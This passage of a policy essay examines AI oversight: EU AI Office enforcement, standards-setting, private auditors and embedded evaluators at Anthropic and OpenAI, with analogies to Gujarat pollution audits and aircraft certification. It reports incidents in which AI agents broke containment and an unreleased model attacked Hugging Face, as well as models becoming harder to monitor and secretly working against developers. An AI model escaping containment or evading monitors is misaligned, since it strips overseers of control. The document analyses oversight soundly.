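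The €15 million figure matters only for companies with sales below €500 million. The Commission could fine a company with sales of $20 billion at most $600 million. In the earlier hypothetical example of a conflict of interest, releasing early left the company $400 million better off. A $600 million fine would cancel that gain only if the company thought it had at least a two-thirds chance of paying it. A large developer would probably worry more about losing its European customers. Still, a fine has one advantage over a lawsuit, because the Commission can punish negligence before anyone is harmed, without a victim having to prove what caused a disaster.

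### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" with developers a first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Office had held such dialogues for a year before those powers took effect.

The European Commission sent AI companies its first formal requests for information in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The fullest account is Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It dates the requests to August 29, which must be wrong if Borak's report is right. It says the Commission sent one set of requests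 to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom it did not name, asking about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published an adequate summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal dialogues. On this account, the figure of 30 refers to companies in a dispute about copyright and paperwork, and the number that had to answer questions about safety is unknown.

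The Office heard about the summer's break-ins early. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this presumably means before the company admitted its part, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies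 had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The small French site KultureGeek says in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* that the Commission had the replies by November 24.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

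The Commission received the companies' written answers four months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is not slow for a legal investigation but would be far too slow to stop a dangerous model. The companies had published a good deal about the incidents by then, and the Commission has not made their replies public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether requiring them to answer produced any information they had not already disclosed voluntarily.

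Political pressure could affect the Office's enforcement. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that the investigations could raise tensions. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to delay a case or soften a penalty.

### Models that escape during a test

The Commission's legal position may also be weak. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the Office will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

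This answer would let the Commission punish an escape but would do little to prevent one, because a company would have no duty under the Act to contain a test model until containment had failed. Article 55 may offer a better argument because, as KultureGeek points out, it obliges developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and development happens before release. Bloomberg's sources appear to make a similar argument when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Act also exempts research, and only a court can decide how far that exemption reaches. If the companies win, a public body with the strongest powers in the world will have no authority over the period before release, when the summer's accidents happened.

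### Research, purchased evaluations and the scientific panel

Legal access is of little use to the AI Office unless it can examine what it receives. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen gave the figure after the Mythos model raised doubts about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency gives the Commission some support, and Anthropic offered the agency access to Mythos.

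The Office also buys expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, with one part of the contract set aside for evaluating AI agents. This is quicker than building a laboratory, and Article 92 allows it. But experts who evaluate a model for the Office must meet the Act's conditions, including independence from AI developers, and many people with the right experience have worked for those developers.

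The Office relies on a panel of 60 experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for scientific advice. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The Act also lets the panel send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation, and ask the Commission to demand information from a company. Panel members can also carry out evaluations themselves.

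The panel is still at an early stage. It contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the time of that meeting, on November 23, AISI had been testing models for about three years, while the panel's members were still working out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

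Uuk describes an open letter in which three policy organizations, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to close this gap. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to verify those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. This is a fair description of the problem, because the Office can fine a company for a false answer only after finding out that it is false.

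### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough or which safeguards are adequate. Until a formal European standard exists, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills that gap, and developers can use it to show that they are meeting their obligations.

Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission, consulting companies, academics and campaign groups. Bengio led one of the groups behind its safety provisions. The experts published the Code on July 10, 2025, less than a year after the Act became law and about three weeks before the developers' duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of systemic-risk models. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft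 and the French company Mistral among the signatories.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can still break the law. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the Code. The group, based in Brussels, campaigns against corporate lobbying. Even if the accusation is right, the companies had to persuade the Code's authors, whereas company employees help write formal standards as committee members.

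### From a requirement to a standard

The EU's usual way of turning a broad legal duty into a technical rule is a harmonized standard. Since 1985, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies. Most current AI standards work concerns what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but Article 40 of the Act provides the same route for general-purpose models. The requirement that a high-risk system be accurate shows how the process works:

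1. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no number.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations made up of national standards bodies, to develop a standard.
3. Their joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" but do not take part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
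4. The national standards bodies comment on the draft and vote.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
6. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the accuracy requirement. This is the presumption of conformity.

A company can decline to follow the standard, but it must then show by other means that its system is accurate enough. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes the incentive to follow a harmonized standard as too strong for most firms to ignore. The committee's choices therefore have much of the practical force of law.

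Suppose the software judges 1,000 applicants and makes 50 mistakes, so it is 95 percent accurate. A majority group accounts for 900 of the applicants and a minority group for 100. The software makes 27 mistakes about the majority, a rate of 3 percent, and 23 about the minority, a rate of 23 percent. It would pass a standard that requires 95 percent accuracy overall but fail one that requires 95 percent accuracy in each group. The Act's word "appropriate" doesn't settle which test is right, so the committee makes the initial decision.

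The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard it dislikes, but then companies have to wait even longer for one. Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", for example when the standards bodies miss their deadline, but it would then need people who could write them.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission wanted the standards by August 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date. According to an undated European Commission page, the committee started on June 1, 2021, three years before the Act became law. For much of that period, its members were therefore working from a text that legislators were still changing. They also had to agree on questions that had no established answer, and most of them had other jobs.

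Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, estimated that companies would need at least 12 months to apply a standard after its publication and would get less. Kilian has an interest in the matter, as the head of an AI testing company and a board member of the German AI industry association, but a year is not excessive for rebuilding a product and its paperwork.

The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A committee's lateness helped delay a law that an elected parliament had passed. The deadline that OpenAI proposed for the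 American center's tests carries a similar risk.

### Who sits on JTC 21

The best figures on the committee's membership come from its critics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the breakdown for companies and consultancies, and the campaigners' questions to the Commission give the shares for academia and civil society.

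| Members of JTC 21, January 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia | about 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | about 13 | 9% |
| Others | about 29 | 20% |

Almost a quarter of the members from companies and consultancies represented American firms. The 55 percent figure for industry includes consultants, some of whom may not have had large technology companies as clients. Without them, companies had well under half the members, but still four times as many as civil society.

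Standards committees don't normally pay the people who write for them, so their employers have to cover salary and travel. That is a small expense for a company that will sell its product under the finished standard, but a charity or university department may have to give up a large part of someone's working year for work that brings in few publications or donations. The EU helps fund a few representative bodies, such as the consumer group ANEC, but the difference in resources would produce an imbalance on the committees even if nobody intended one.

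### The dispute over industry's part

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) argues that the EU's system of harmonized standards, built for machine safety and chemicals in toys, is unsuited to AI because the EU has never before used it to implement rules on fundamental rights and fairness. A private body with many industry members can reasonably decide how to measure the lead in a toy, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how often software may wrongly reject minority applicants.

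The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's part in the process in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president.

In its answer to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) pointed out that trade unions, consumer groups and organizations for children's rights and equality take part in the work, and said its own officials were following the committee, JTC 21, "much more than usual". JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which reviews a newsletter meant to bring more people into the process. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025), produced with help from Europe's trade union confederation, went to more than 250 people in February 2025.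 The newsletter is a useful way to tell outsiders about the work, but it doesn't pay for the time they would need to help draft standards.

Defenders of industry's role in setting standards argue, with some justification, that only practitioners know what can be measured. An engineer who has built recruitment software knows which records it keeps, which tests give a different result each time, and which tests a developer could pass without improving the product. A committee of lawyers and campaigners might write a requirement that nobody could check. Kilian and colleagues also complain of unequal influence in the committees and worry about the burden on startups, so companies do not always share the same interests.

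But knowing how to measure mistakes doesn't determine how many are acceptable. In the recruitment example, engineers are the right people to explain how to count errors in each group and how many applicants a reliable test needs. They have no special authority on whether 23 percent is too high, and their employer may save money if the committee decides it isn't. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because choosing overall accuracy as the measure already allows worse treatment of the minority. Company engineers should therefore help write the tests, but people who answer to the public should choose the measure and the limit.

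The membership figures show who could influence the standards, but not that companies weakened any of them. Outsiders would have to compare successive drafts to find out, and all ongoing projects are confidential, according to the December 2025 edition of the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. When it next requests a standard, the Commission could ask for the drafts and each member's proposed changes to be published, so that others can check the critics' claim.

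## Private auditors as an alternative

AISI has no legal powers, the US center has little protection against the White House, and the EU's AI Office has few people who can test a model. Many researchers and legislators therefore prefer to let private experts check the companies, with government at most deciding who is qualified. American bills use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a private body that government has licensed or designated to assess AI systems.

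### The case for private checking

Brundage and colleagues want an industry of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, so that the public would not have to trust companies to judge themselves or depend on government alone for expertise and speed.

Events in 2026 support the case for private auditors on speed and money. METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened, while the European Commission waited until late November for written answers. In August METR announced it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is nearly five times what the US center has for this year, although the commitments may cover several years. A private body can use such money to compete with the companies' salaries, which civil service pay rules often prevent public institutions from doing. A president also cannot replace a private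 body's director.

Competition is another advantage. If one of several private evaluators had to pause its tests, as AISI did after its accident, the others could continue. Different evaluators could also test the same claim by different methods.

Private inspection has also worked for other dangerous machines. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which was the beginning of the TÜV organizations that now inspect cars and medical devices. But boiler owners had a strong motive to pay for inspections, because an explosion would wreck their own premises. AI developers have less of this motive, because if someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital loses far more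 than the developer.

Private evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with deep access to unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

No auditor can yet be sure that a company isn't deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits from 1 to 4 by how much confidence they justify. The best current work reaches level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor would see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Only level 4 would rule out serious deception, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. A public laboratory would face the same technical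 limit.

### What the laws require

A report that California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", with outside evaluations and legal protection for the people who carry them out. Several states passed laws on AI auditors the following year. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare those laws with the proposals in Congress:

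| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it sets up a pilot with up to five IVOs | Department of Consumer Protection |
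| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers every year from 2028 | No agency named |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, the largest frontier developers every six months | US Commerce Department |

California will examine an IVO's expertise, independence and methods, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor that is competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but it names no agency to decide who qualifies. A developer could use a California-approved IVO for its Illinois audit. The strength of the Illinois requirement will depend largely on whether an auditor that relies on a developer's fees counts as financially independent.

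Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer, because a company that passes can use the result as evidence in its defense if someone sues. In the earlier calculation, this lowers s, the share of the harm that the company expects to pay. A strict check also requires the company to lower p, the probability of an accident, and the public may be better off overall. If the check is lenient, the company gets the legal protection without becoming safer, so it has a reason to look for a lenient IVO.

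The FRONTIER AI Act and the draft Great American AI Act would both make audits compulsory nationwide. Anthropic has also circulated a bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would let government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under that threshold, government could not act on an auditor's report of a serious but smaller danger.

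Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures address catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect ordinary harms. They point out that an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that evaluate AI, which would get more business from a broader mandate, but the gap is real. Strauss and colleagues found much the same gap in published research.

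Annual audits are also better suited to assessing companies than individual models. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so an audit of one version would be of little use in judging the next five. An annual auditor would do better to examine how a company tests its models and decides on releases, and leave each new model to a quicker check.

### The commitments of September 2026

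The companies acted without waiting for these laws. On September 12, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

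On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, to test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Each company's spending would average at least $200 million a year, about 13 times the US center's current annual budget. The companies announced the deal before they had settled what Faculty would see or how it would report.

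Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from government or a common pool, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern it, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. The letter's minimum conditions did not rule out a fixed fee from the company under evaluation. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so it could earn money from installing the models that Faculty evaluates.

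METR joined Anthropic's program in October. Six of its employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

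OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
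- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training and help correct unwanted behavior. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor, and its work may do the most to improve the models. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the two roles by barring independent verification organizations (IVOs) from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Since 2002, American law has similarly barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

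### Who controls the evaluators

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI chose Transluce, must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final decision is made within OpenAI's corporate structure.

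Transluce's announcement does not mention who can end the pilot early, but OpenAI would hardly need that power. The pilot lasts only six weeks. Both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI may read the pilot's report before agreeing to the terms of the next assessment.

Transluce writes its own report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the board's safety committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not. Transluce can still disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether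 the restrictions affected its conclusions.

Anthropic has given METR more freedom than it has given newer partners. NDTV reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a newer partner and nonprofit that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators might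 take secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make a small evaluator more dependent on one company and prevent some of the comparisons between competitors that AISI can make.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But without a fixed limit, a company could use the same rule to postpone an embarrassing report until after a release.

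Evaluators also need to talk to employees. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and nobody outside the company can easily tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, interviews will be less useful as a result, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

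OpenAI's November terms do little to remove that fear. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee it has not approved in advance, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by HeadTopics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

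Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, whom OpenAI had admitted voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Because both promises were voluntary, OpenAI could choose which one to be measured against.

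### Why it matters who hires the auditor

An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If an honest but harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $3 million. A falsely reassuring report costs the auditor money only if someone exposes it. If exposure has a 5 percent chance and would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $1 million, which is $2 million less than that of the honest report.

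This result changes if someone other than the developer assigns the work, because the auditor no longer loses $3 million by annoying the developer. It also changes if someone rechecks audits often enough to raise the chance of exposure above 15 percent, because leniency then costs the auditor more than honesty.

Competition among auditors makes the problem worse when the client chooses the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on those grades and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. Competition improves quality only if the buyer wants an accurate assessment, and a developer about to release a model may prefer a quick and favorable one.

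### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported to the state regulator, but the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

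Their sample was 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing rules and randomly selected 233 for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward or punish it.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

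The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old rules and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, when 59 percent actually did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were falsifying them.

Auditors working under the reform were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

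Emissions at the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. They faced the most risk from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and tended to reserve these penalties for the worst cases.

### How far the result carries over to AI

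The experiment shows that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work. Plants in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeated measurements together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the common pool. A government that copied only the pool could not expect an 80 percent reduction in false reports.

Repeated measurements are harder to arrange for AI. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and get a number to compare with the first technician's. An audit of an AI company often ends in a judgment that no instrument can check, such as whether a model would deceive its operators. A second team could still examine the same model, transcripts and documents. If the two teams disagreed, the overseer would know something was wrong, but if both used the same flawed method, they could agree and be mistaken.

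Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many plants, but there are only a few frontier developers and a few groups able to evaluate them. With three qualified evaluators, a developer would get each one for about a third of its audits, often enough to build a relationship. Some groups also specialize, so a random draw could send an expert in biology to assess a hacking risk.

The problem in Gujarat was also cruder than any known problem with today's AI evaluators. METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies they examine, and they have reputations to protect. A common pool would probably affect them less than it affected Gujarat's auditors. It would matter more for commercial audit firms, more of which will enter the market if Illinois makes audits compulsory.

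Perhaps the most important difference between Gujarat's pollution audits and California's SB 813 is enforcement. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. SB 813 will produce better-qualified evaluators, but it gives no official a duty to act on what they find.

### Ways to separate payment from selection

In the simplest design, which needs no pool, the regulator chooses the reviewer and the company pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order independent expert reviews of financial companies this way. An AI regulator could do the same if it had the staff to choose reviewers well.

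Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary pool to which the leading companies would each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion a year would pay $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million. A nonprofit fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none grew too close to one company. But a company could stop paying after a report it dislikes, and the whole industry could let the fund shrink. A charge on capital spending would also raise little from developers that rent their computers.

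Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory levy, with fees that reflect how much evaluation each company's products need. Their system would work as follows:

1. A law obliges companies to pay in advance into a fund with its own administrator, over whom neither companies nor IVOs have any control.
2. Qualified IVOs submit a plan for each evaluation, including the access they need.
3. A committee with fixed terms chooses among them, or rotates the work. The company can object only to a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications.
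4. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes each stage, whatever it finds.
5. A protected reserve pays for other evaluators to repeat or extend the work when there is reason to doubt it.

This is close to the Gujarat reform and goes further than the American system of financial auditing, which often serves as the model. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to inspect auditors' work and funded it with a compulsory fee on public companies, but those companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

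Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund reviews of their products by a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration. A levy on AI developers could similarly fund a public laboratory, just as easily as it could fund private auditors. The argument for a levy is strong, but it is not a reason to prefer either option.

| Who pays | Who selects | What influence remains |
|---|---|---|
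| The company, as with Accenture at Anthropic | The company | Fees, access, future work and jobs |
| Donors, as with METR and Transluce | The company | Access, future invitations, jobs and donors' interests |
| The company, by order of a regulator | The regulator, if it uses its power to choose | Access, jobs and pressure on the regulator |
| A voluntary pool | The fund | Access, jobs and the companies' power to stop contributing |
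| A compulsory levy | An independent administrator | Jobs, shared opinions and political pressure on the administrator |

The most important remaining influence is access to the company. An evaluator that earns nothing from a company still needs an invitation to do its work, and it may not be invited back after a critical report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism of AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. No code of conduct can solve the problem, because the company controls access, but a law could. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an arbitrator would decide disputes over access, and an IVO could report that it did not get enough evidence, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

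Conflicts of interest over jobs are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman says the employment rules in AEF-1 don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore negotiate a job with a much higher salary at a company while still judging its model. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move in either direction between companies and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include such periods. Long waiting periods would shrink an already small supply of qualified people. Public bodies have the same difficulty, since AISI and the US center both recruited senior scientists from AI companies.

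Donors can also have conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and critics including David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money does not fully answer these objections, because a donor who owns shares in one developer may gain from a harsh report on another. A levy would make evaluators less dependent on such donors.

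Funding rules would not change how evaluators think. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy and Technology that found many evaluators share friends, professional circles and ideas about AI risk with employees of the companies they study. Even honest evaluators may therefore overlook the same dangers as the company. A fund could reduce this risk by paying people from medicine, education or accident investigation to evaluate AI, though they would need time to learn the technology.

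### What private auditors leave to government

Kalkar and colleagues treat an IVO's findings as evidence and leave regulators and courts to decide what follows from them. Someone in government would therefore still need enough expertise to understand a disputed report and enough authority to stop a release.

Government would also have to judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, with government approving its standards. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to recheck a random selection of evaluations, as well as the most consequential ones. Both proposals need people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Aviation regulators need the same ability when they let a manufacturer's employees carry out checks on their behalf.

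Licensing would also give politicians a way to influence private auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act would give the licensing power to the Commerce Department, whose testing center lost two directors this year and reportedly had to stop publishing assessments. An administration that disliked an evaluator could deny or revoke its license. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to a court.

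## Aircraft and nuclear safety

The United States has divided safety work between companies and government in nearly opposite ways in aviation and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking of a new aircraft on its behalf, a practice called delegation. In nuclear power, government laboratories did much of the safety research, under a commission that both licensed reactors and promoted them. Both systems failed badly at least once, and the reasons bear on how much AI safety work should move from companies to public institutions.

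### How delegation works

An American company cannot sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The fullest account of how the agency shares that work with Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation of two crashes. In outline, the process at the time worked like this:

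1. Boeing proposed how it would show that the design met each safety rule.
2. The FAA decided which tasks to keep and which to delegate. It was supposed to keep whatever was new or critical to safety and to delegate what was routine or well understood.
3. About 1,500 Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, did the delegated work. They judged on the FAA's behalf whether the design complied with the rules.
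4. Boeing managers and advisers handled most communication between the representatives and the FAA's engineers.
5. The FAA reviewed some of the delegated work, chosen according to risk, and issued the certificate.

Boeing appointed, paid and supervised the representatives. Under an older system, the FAA had chosen individual engineers, each of whom had a regular contact at the agency. A program that began in 2005 let the agency authorize a whole company instead, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching its own experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system had removed that check. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

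The FAA delegated more certification work to Boeing as the 737 MAX neared completion. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. The agency had kept the other 12 tasks and the final decision.

### MCAS and what the FAA did not know

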